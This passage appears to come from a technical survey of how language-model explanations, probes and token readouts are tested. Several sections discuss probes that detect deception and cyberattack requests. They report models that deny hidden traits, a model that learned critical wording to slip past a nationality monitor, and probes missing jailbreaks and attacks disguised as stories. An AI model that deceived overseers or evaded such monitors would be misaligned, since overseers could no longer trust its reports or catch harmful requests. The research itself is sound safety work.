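The model loses the second route to the answer if the task is too hard to solve without writing out its reasoning. METR's August 2025 study used questions that models could not feasibly answer without a clue, and some of the clues could only be used with a chain of thought. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using the clue.

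This result fits the argument that long sequential computations have to pass through the text. However, the monitor only had to detect that the model used the clue, not identify every other factor in the answer. A chain of thought could therefore pass this test and still omit factors that matter to a rejected applicant.

The set of tasks that require written reasoning also changes between models. Opus 4.5 solved nearly half of the competition problems above without any written reasoning, so its working on those problems need not appear in the text. A safety case that relies on a model needing written reasoning must show, for each new model, that it still can't do the dangerous task without it.

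### Predicting the answer to a changed question

An explanation that describes how a model decides should also help a reader predict what it will decide next. If a model answers that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly", a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this property counterfactual simulatability: how well an explanation lets people infer the model's answers to changed versions of the question. They measured it as precision:

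precision = correct predictions / changed questions for which the explanation implies an answer

In one example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because pork is uncommon in a Muslim-majority country. A reader would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it is not. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision on yes-or-no questions was about 80% and did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations.

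Precision by itself doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because a reader might have predicted many of the answers anyway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have a predictor guess twice, once knowing only the model's original answer and once after reading its explanation as well. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

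normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In another small example, the lender has declined Applicant C, who has an income of 24,000 and a postcode in the North. A predictor who doesn't know that the real income limit is 30,000 guesses the decisions on five changed forms, first with no explanation and then with each of three different explanations.

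| Changed form | Actual decision | No explanation | "Income below 30,000" | "Income below 40,000" | "High-risk postcode" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000, South | decline | decline | decline | decline | approve |
| 28,000, North | decline | decline | decline | decline | decline |
| 33,000, North | approve | decline | approve | decline | decline |
| 36,000, South | approve | decline | approve | decline | approve |
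| 45,000, North | approve | approve | approve | approve | decline |
| Correct guesses | | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The true explanation has a normalised gain of (1 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 1. The one with the wrong limit scores 0, and the one that attributes the decision to the postcode scores (0.4 − 0.6) / 0.4 = −0.5, since it makes the predictor less accurate. A hint test records only whether an explanation mentions a factor, so it could not detect the error in the letter that gave the limit as 40,000. A prediction test can detect it, provided that some of the changed forms fall between the two limits.

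Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most pairs were based on real records about subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, with at most two features differing between the two records. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, predicted the tested models' answers. Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models. The normalised gain, which is the share of the gap between unaided and perfect prediction that the explanations closed, ranged from 11% to 37%.

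Any sensible account of the case might help a reader as much as the model's own explanation. To check, the team replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was consistently better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones, so a model with no access to the first one's workings provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. The borrowed reasons may still have been correct, since models that agree on an answer may weigh the same factors. But most of the gain is evidence that the explanations were useful, and only the small remainder suggests that models know something about themselves that other models don't.

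In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. One such case was a driving dilemma in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it swerved. Neither explanation mentioned sex, and each might have seemed reasonable by itself.

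Some of these errors occur because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, not because its explanations are bad. Even a predictor that knew the most likely answer of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to every question would reach a normalised gain of only 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

The average gain also depended on the choice of changed questions, ranging from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes records, so a good score on medical records is weak evidence about moral choices. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. The predictors were language models, not the people who would rely on the explanations. Hong and Roth ran the before-and-after comparison with both human users and language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users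 Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), also with positive results.

Prediction has an advantage over editing because it can test an explanation that didn't cause the answer, such as a lender's letter written after the decision. In a forum summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that this will matter more as models do more of their reasoning within a single pass and their explanations increasingly play no part in producing the answer.

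### Training for predictability

If predictability can be measured, developers can also train for it. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) gave a model pairs of questions. A second model, the simulator, read the first model's chain of thought for one question and predicted the first model's answer to the other. In one version, the two questions differed only in a cue, such as the user's own opinion. When the simulator guessed wrong, the first model rewrote its chain of thought to state the cue's influence. Training then favoured chains of thought that led to correct predictions and discouraged the others.

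After training, the simulator detected 87% of influential cues on a set of logic questions, up from 12%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. The trained model still followed cues. When asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's doughnut, it argued that it was, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's opinion and answered no. Before training, it had given the same answer without mentioning the opinion. Greater openness did not require longer texts, as the average length went from 137 words to 133.

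The improvement was much narrower than those figures suggest. On ordinary changed questions without cues, prediction improved by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this was because the model's answers had become easier to guess, not because its reasoning had become more informative. Training on cues did not carry over to ordinary questions. It did carry over to new cues that favoured an answer, but barely to cues against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. A combined score for detections and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against. Hase and Potts have shown that a model can learn to disclose a known type of influence, which is useful to a developer who can list the influences to worry about. Their results are weaker evidence that the model will disclose an influence nobody listed.

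### Reports checked against a known rule

All these tests have to infer the model's reasons from its behaviour, because nobody knows the true rule. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, dealt with this by training a rule into the model. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make; "Macbeth", for example, was always choosing between flats. The options differed in five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. The character preferred the option with the higher score:

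score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₅*a*₅

where *a* is the amount of an attribute and *w* its weight. Suppose that only two attributes differ, and that Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −40. A flat with 0.9 units of light and 0.8 of height scores 72 − 32 = 40, and one with 0.6 and 0.1 scores 48 − 4 = 44, so Macbeth takes the darker flat with the lower ceiling. Common sense would not suggest that preference, which is why the weights were random.

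The team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. It then used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights each model was using, and asked the model in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute. The reported and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Before this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the reports can't have been guesses from general knowledge. The models also could not have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they did not see those choices when they reported.

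Further training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75. More importantly, it helped with preferences the team had not trained in. For 100 new characters, whose tastes the models had to supply themselves, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. The best result Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting the weights behind their own choices is about 0.80.

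These results cover models from 2024 and one kind of decision, a weighted sum of a few attributes. They show that a model can report what drives its choices when asked about the right attributes, whereas a hint test measures what the model mentions without being asked. Correlation is also a lenient score, because a model that reported every weight at half its true size would still get a perfect 1. And it compares the average of ten reports with a pattern across 50 choices, so it doesn't establish that a report is right about any single decision.

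Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models found their weights by introspection. Training on the choices may have taught the models both to choose by certain weights and to describe themselves as having those weights. In that case, later training that changed the choices might leave the descriptions unchanged.

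## Probes trained on internal states

A probe uses a model's internal states, whereas hint, editing and prediction tests start from what the model writes. A probe can therefore find information that the text leaves out, but only about a property its builders chose in advance, such as whether a reply is a lie.

### Building a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the lender's model stores an applicant's postcode. The work has four steps:

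1. Run the model on many applications and save the internal state *h* from one layer each time.
2. Label each state 1 for North or 0 for South.
3. Fit a weight vector *w*, with one weight for each number in the state, and a constant *b*, so that the probe's scores match the labels.
4. Test the probe on applications that played no part in the fitting.

The probe is linear because its score is a weighted sum, which a standard formula turns into a probability:

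score = *w* · *h* + *b* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

*P*(North) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Logistic regression is the most common way to fit a probe's weights. It minimises the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. This loss is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most to the average.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares this with a simpler method that needs no fitting and just subtracts the average state of one group from the average state of the other. For the four loan applicants, with incomes in thousands, the northerners' states are (52, 1) and (24, 1) and the southerners' are (41, 0) and (19, 0). The averages are (38, 1) and (30, 0), so *w* = (8, 1). This probe mostly measures income, because the northerners happen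 to earn more on average. It ranks B, a well-paid southerner, above C, a poorly paid northerner, and its AUROC is only 0.75. Logistic regression would find the direction (0, 1) and separate the groups perfectly. Using matched pairs that differ only in the property of interest also solves the problem, because the subtraction cancels whatever the two members share.

A linear probe can miss information that the model uses. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that linear probes usually succeed because a transformer's own parts, including the unembedding, read the residual stream through linear maps. To test this, they replaced the unembedding of a small transformer with a nonlinear network and trained the model on modular division. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but in some runs a linear probe on its internal states reached only about 20%.

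### Did the probe find it or learn it?

A flexible probe can learn a task by memorising examples, even if the model has not organised its states in a way that helps. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with random labels. Their real task was to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech, using the internal states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. No rule of grammar helps with such labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The gap between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

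selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its slightly higher accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, since it did nearly as well on the control task, whose labels are meaningless. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

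The method assumes that the states contain nothing that helps with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this, because a state that identifies a word also gives a probe what it needs to look up that word's random label. The paper's own probe scored 74.48% on such labels, which made it look unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite.

A control is more informative when it targets a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting a state from a chain of thought will succeed. Transplanting states from early positions works more often than transplanting later ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of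 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so they must have used information besides position.

### Dead salmons and random networks

Another control applies the same analysis to an untrained network. Neuroscientists ran a similar control in 2009, when they scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of the brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. It had tested a great many points without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

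*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI research. Researchers have obtained plausible-looking findings from networks with random weights using all of these methods:

- probes
- feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input mattered
- sparse autoencoders, which break internal states into large sets of features
- circuit discovery, which looks for the components that carry out a task
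- causal abstraction, which matches a network's workings to a simpler algorithm

The paper proposes comparing the trained network with *B* copies whose weights are random:

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

If 7 of 100 random copies match the trained network, *p* is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

In one experiment, researchers trained probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the internal states of BERT, a language model from 2018. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer did their results differ significantly from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random copies. This comparison measures how much training added, so the other layers may still contain information about parts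 of speech. The words themselves carry much of that information, and it survives a pass through random layers.

A third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The raw word vectors of Pythia-160M, a small language model, explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones. Training the layers therefore improved the predictions, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

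The paper concludes that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the result of a poll. They should state what question it answers, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They should also report the uncertainty and test the result against alternatives such as a random network. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. The paper also responds to the objection that better methods will solve these problems without a statistical framework. It argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are themselves statistical.

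### Testing whether the model uses the property

A probe can pass both controls and still detect a property that plays no part in the model's decision. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy examined this problem in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021). *Amnesic Probing* (2020), by Elazar and colleagues, notes that this work found models encode linguistic properties even when the task does not require them.

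Elazar and colleagues proposed removing a property from a model's internal states and observing how the model's behaviour changes. For example, they erased part-of-speech information from BERT's states and measured the effect on its word predictions. Across their experiments, a high probe score for a property did not mean that the model used it to predict words.

The simplest way to remove a property is to subtract the part of the state that lies along the probe's direction:

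*h*′ = *h* − ((*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)) *w*

For applicant A, whose state is (52, 1), removing the direction (0, 1) gives (52, 0). This removes the postcode but keeps the income, and the model still approves the loan. Removing the direction (8, 1), which came from subtracting the averages, gives roughly (0.7, −5.4). This wipes out almost all of A's income, so the model declines the loan, and the tester wrongly concludes that the postcode mattered. A change in behaviour is good evidence that the model used the removed information only if the removal left everything else intact.

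The opposite error occurs when a model stores the same information twice. *Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example in which two components each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Erasing one copy doesn't change the output, although both copies feed into it. *Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test* (2026) cautions in its title against reading too much into such a result. Training a new probe after the erasure can reveal whether the information is still there.

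### High-stakes conversations and cyberattacks

When a probe serves as a detector, it matters less whether the model uses the information the probe finds or where that information came from. A developer who wants to block dangerous requests needs a probe that catches them, raises few false alarms and works on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers also use probes to flag clinical hazards and to predict answers early, but much of the work on detectors concerns misuse and deception.

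In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The probes were trained on the states of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, as it read examples written by GPT-4o. The researchers removed examples that a simple word count could classify, so that the probes could not rely on a few telltale words. They tested the probes on six other datasets, also labelled by GPT-4o, which included medical notes and real conversations with chatbots.

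At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model monitor caught 55%. If 1,000 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would find 430 of them and raise 990 false alarms. That is too many false alarms if each one cuts off a user, but acceptable if each only sends the conversation to a better monitor. Probes suit this first filtering because they reuse states the model has already computed, so they need about a millionth of the computation of a language model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues found that sending only the uncertain cases to a language model gave better results than either method alone for the same amount of computation. Adding as few as 32 training examples from the setting where the probe would run also improved the probe considerably.

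Google uses probes in its Gemini products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed them on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Experts labelled both attack requests and harmless requests that resemble them, such as a question about how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. The team trained its main probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on very long prompts and on attempts to disguise an attack.

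| Test | Simple linear probe | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed: attacks in long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
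| Missed: attacks spread over a conversation | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The simple probe averages its score over every token, so a short attack inside a long prompt barely changes the result. If 50 tokens score +10 and the other 999,950 score −1, the average is about −0.999. The selected probe computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest one. This solved the long-prompt problem without any long training examples, but the probe still missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

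Such differences don't show up in overall error rates. The team chose the alarm threshold using a weighted error that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. On that measure, the selected probe had an error of 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.04%. Referring about 8% of cases from the probe to Flash gave a lower error than either alone. These results support using the probe as one layer of defence, though Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that it does little against attackers who adapt to it.

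### Detecting deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect strategic deception. In each training pair, one system prompt told the model to be honest and the other told it to be deceptive, but both replies contained the same unfinished true statement, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". Since the replies were identical, any difference between the internal states had to come from the instruction. The team then tested the probes on unfamiliar cases, including one in which a model hides insider trading from its manager.

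Apollo reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies with a 1% false alarm rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. With the code corrected, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

The same study tested detectors on 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden trait. One assumed that the user was female and adapted its French grammar accordingly, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing scores 0.5. The Apollo method's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on models prompted to lie to 0.52 on the model organisms. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still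 partly ranked lies above honest replies, but its threshold no longer separated them well.

A new probe that read the model's internal state as the model answered "did you lie?" did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, but the comparison favoured this method because the researchers had kept only cases in which the chain of thought revealed the hidden belief.

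von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found one reason for such failures. They had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and compared the characters' answers with the models' ordinary truthful ones. A probe built with Apollo's paired instructions separated the two well, with an AUROC of 0.862. But only the false answers followed a flat-earther prompt, so the probe could have been detecting the prompt. When both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt, its AUROC fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing.

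In another test, the instruction was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets. The test compared "(13)", which is correct but uses the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. The Apollo-style probe scored only 0.170, so it usually rated "[11]" as the more honest answer. Honesty and following instructions were correlated in its training data.

Von Klinski and colleagues then added training examples in which obeying the instruction meant giving a false answer. The resulting probe scored 0.976 when both answers followed the same character prompt, a substantial improvement. The team had designed the training to remove the shortcuts it knew about, but there are probably others, because an earlier probe on Gemma 4 passed all three tests for known shortcuts almost perfectly and still scored 0.171 on the character test.

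A single probe may not detect every kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes aimed at a particular type, such as evasion or forgery, ranked among the top three for that type in only 8 of 16 cases.

### Why deception is hard to label

A probe needs labelled examples. Experts can label a request for help with a cyberattack by reading it, but deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to tell whether a deception detector works.

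It can be difficult to tell whether a model is following a strategy or acting on reflex. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its reason, or it may just have acquired a habit of harsher wording. The summaries look the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which explanation is correct.

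Role-play causes a similar problem, because a model that treats the exchange as fiction may not be trying to deceive anyone. One test casts the model as a secret service agent who has a reason to lie to the president about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also wrote stage directions about its rigid posture and steady gaze. When the researchers asked who would write prompts like those in this test, it often suggested an AI safety researcher.

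A prompt can also change what the model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Alibaba's Qwen, it kept to that identity under most questioning. Calling its answers lies would assume that it still believed it was Gemini.

The public dataset Liars' Bench uses a stricter rule for one kind of case. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), it counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This rules out ignorance, but not role-play or a change of belief. Labels based on the chain of thought are clearer when the model writes down its intention to deceive, but they count deception as honest whenever the model doesn't, which is when an overseer most needs a probe.

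Cooney and colleagues point out that the problem is partly circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build reliable tests only from lies that some other method can already expose. Similarly, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that, in practice, a developer whose model has never been caught deceiving anyone may have no deceptive examples to train on.

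Training pressure can also weaken a detector, since a model may learn to evade it.

### Does oversight need reasons as well?

A probe that blocks cyberattack requests can prevent harm without showing what the model believes or why it would have answered them. Its builders can measure its errors on labelled requests, compare it with other monitors and send doubtful cases for a second check. Cooney and colleagues use the term "weak hope" for the corresponding position on lie detection, that a detector can help an audit even if it detects general misbehaviour instead of lying.

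They contrast this with a "strong hope" that detectors could support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain harmful goal. Such claims would help an investigator who has seen one dangerous action determine whether it was a mistake or part of a plan the model will pursue again. They conclude that current methods fall far short of the strong hope, but that the weak hope remains plausible.

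Users also need to know what a probe responds to in order to predict which new cases it will misclassify. The Apollo-style probe, for example, seemed to detect dishonesty until a test separated truth from obedience. The direction that best detects a behaviour also may not be the one that drives it. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression best detected deception and high-stakes situations, but adding the difference between group averages to the model's states changed its behaviour more effectively. The pattern was reversed for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

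Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue for building explanations into a model from the start instead of adding them after training. Their eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, passes its predictions through a layer of human-readable concepts, so that each token's score is an exact sum of contributions from those concepts and a remainder. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This design explains a prediction more directly than a probe can, but the remainder has no human-readable label, and developers would have to train new models to use the approach.

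How useful a probe is by itself depends on the decision. A probe can be good enough for filtering cyberattack requests without an explanation, because developers have labelled examples, known error rates and a second monitor for doubtful cases. For deception, the labels are too uncertain to establish how reliable the probe is. Even a probe that detected postcodes perfectly would not be enough for a rejected loan applicant, because it can't show whether the postcode affected the decision.

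## Reading words from internal states: the logit lens and the Jacobian lens

A token readout lists words from the model's own vocabulary, without needing labelled examples or a property chosen in advance, as a probe does. A researcher may therefore find a word that nobody thought to look for. This makes token readouts attractive for oversight, because an auditor can't build a probe for a reason nobody has thought of.

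### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A model applies its unembedding only to the last layer. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies it to an earlier layer instead:

logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* norm(*h*))

Here *h* is the internal state, *U* is the unembedding, and "norm" is a rescaling step the model applies just before the unembedding. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped its remaining layers. Computing it requires no training and very little computation.

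The logit lens assumes that every layer stores information in the same coordinates. This is roughly true near the end of a model, where few layers remain to change anything, but it often fails earlier. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) compared several token readouts. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars from a description before answering "red". The logit lens showed both "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but less than 58% of the way through the model it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

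The tuned lens, which dates from 2023, learns a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix *A* and a constant vector *b*:

tuned lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* norm(*Ah* + *b*))

Training adjusts *A* and *b* until the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the next token but poor at showing the intermediate steps. On the Mars question, its top word was "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. Training rewards this because any clue about the final answer improves the match. The Anthropic team found that, in the earliest layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from *b*, which is the same for every input.

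### Averaging the effect of small changes

The Anthropic team proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, as a better correction. They measured how small changes at an earlier layer affect the last layer, instead of training a map to predict the output.

Let *h*(*t*) be the state at the earlier layer and word position *t*, and let *f*(*t*′) be the last-layer state at position *t*′. The Jacobian ∂*f*(*t*′)/∂*h*(*t*) is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the change in one number of *f*(*t*′) for each unit of change in one number of *h*(*t*), as long as the change is small. The J-lens uses the average of many such tables:

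*J* = average of ∂*f*(*t*′)/∂*h*(*t*), over many texts and all pairs of positions with *t*′ ≥ *t*

J-lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* norm(*Jh*))

Setting *J* to the identity matrix, which leaves *h* unchanged, gives the logit lens.

Averaging over texts separates what a state tends to make the model say from its effect in one context. Suppose researchers push a state slightly in one direction and record how the scores of three words change.

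| Question | "spider" | "eight" | "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the animal called? | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| How many legs does it have? | +0.5 | +2 | 0 |
| What does it spin? | +0.5 | 0 | +2 |
| Average | +1.33 | +0.67 | +0.67 |

The direction seems to mean "eight" if we look only at the second question. But its largest effect, averaged over all three questions, is on "spider", the concept they share.

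The average also covers later positions in the text, so a word can rank highly even if the model is not about to write it. The team fitted the J-lens on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, similar to pretraining data. They computed *J* once for each layer and could then apply it to any prompt. In their tests, a J-lens fitted on as few as ten texts did better than the logit and tuned lenses.

### A two-token example

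Suppose the lender's model has only two words in its vocabulary, "approve" and "decline", and each internal state contains only two numbers. The unembedding uses the first number as the score for "approve" and the second as the score for "decline". But at a middle layer, the model stores these scores in the opposite order, and later layers swap them.

For one applicant, the middle-layer state is (3, 1). The later layers turn it into (1, 3), and the model declines the application. To find *J*, a researcher raises the first number at the middle layer by 0.1. In one text this raises the second number at the last layer by 0.08, and in another by 0.12. Dividing by 0.1 gives sensitivities of 0.8 and 1.2, which average 1. If the second number has the same average effect on the first, and neither affects itself, then *J* has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Leaving out the rescaling step, the readouts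 are:

| Readout | Score for "approve" | Score for "decline" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, middle layer | 3 | 1 | approve (88%) |
| J-lens, middle layer | 1 | 3 | decline (88%) |
| Model's own output | 1 | 3 | decline (88%) |

The logit lens gives the wrong decision with high confidence, and the J-lens gives the right one. But the J-lens works here only because the later layers do much the same thing in every text. If they swapped the numbers in half of all texts but not in the other half, every entry of *J* would be 0.5. Both words would score 2, so the J-lens could not distinguish an approval from a rejection.

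### J-space

At each layer, the J-lens assigns each token a direction, which the Anthropic team calls the token's J-lens vector. A token's score depends on how far the state extends in that direction. At the middle layer of the lender's model, the vector for "decline" is (1, 0), because the first number in the state later becomes the score for "decline".

A real vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a mixture of enough J-lens vectors can reproduce almost any state. The team therefore defined J-space as the set of states that can be made by mixing only a few J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. They usually allowed at most 25 vectors, since about that many were active above chance at a typical position in the middle layers. The J-space part of a state is the nearest point in J-space. If mixtures in the lender's model were limited to one vector, the J-space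 part of (3, 1) would be (3, 0), leaving a remainder of (0, 1).

In Claude, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the internal states, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would capture. A J-lens readout therefore describes a small part of what a state contains. The rest includes a lot of grammatical and bookkeeping information, but nobody has fully catalogued it.

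The lists contained coherent words only between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Earlier lists were mostly noise, and later ones gave the next token. The paper's title compares the layers in this range to a "global workspace", a term from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes at once.

### What the J-lens can read

Claude Opus 4.5 completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, without writing any working. It needs the sum 21 and the product 42, neither of which appears in the text. In the J-lens rankings, all three numbers were missing from the first third of the model and then rose together. The sum ranked first at about 71% of the model's depth, the product about eight percentage points later, and the answer only in the final layers.

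The model stated none of these steps, so no test of its stated reasoning could have found them. Their order suggests that the model worked through the sum much as a person would, but a word's appearance in a list doesn't prove that the answer depended on it. Researchers can test for that dependence by swapping one such word for another inside the model, which often changes the answer to match.

The J-lens can also show work unrelated to the text the model is writing. The team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the readout moved from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then to "seven". When the model counted to five, its readouts included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

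These are selected examples. The team acknowledges that it could not interpret the top words at some positions, and it hasn't measured how often this happens.

### How often the right word appears

To compare the lenses, the team built six sets of prompts for which it knew the unstated intermediate word in advance. The sets covered two-step factual questions, associations, translation, arithmetic, rhymes and spelling mistakes. A lens succeeded if the word ranked in the top *k* at any layer, and the team combined the results for many values of *k*. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and associations but substantial for the rest. The tuned lens came last and found almost none of the intermediate words for associations and rhymes.

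This scoring rewards a lens for listing the known word but doesn't penalise it for listing wrong ones. It shows that someone who knows what to look for will often find it. The comparison did not measure how often a prominent word is misleading, which a reader who doesn't already know the answer also needs to know.

The J-lens did worst at predicting the model's next token, behind even the logit lens at most layers. The Anthropic team regards this as a strength, because a readout that always showed the next word would not show the steps leading to it. This weakness at next-token prediction also helps explain why the J-lens does badly on GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019. In the smallest version, the logit lens ranks the model's next token higher than the J-lens does at all 11 layers compared, and in the next size up, at 22 of 23. Fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30 makes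 little difference.

A next-token test can't show whether the J-lens finds intermediate steps in GPT-2. But the J-lens also does worse than the logit lens at predicting the tokens one to five places ahead, a test closer to its purpose. The logit lens is unusually effective on GPT-2, so the result may not extend to other small models. Still, a method developed on Claude needs to be checked before it is relied on in a model a thousandth the size of today's larger ones.

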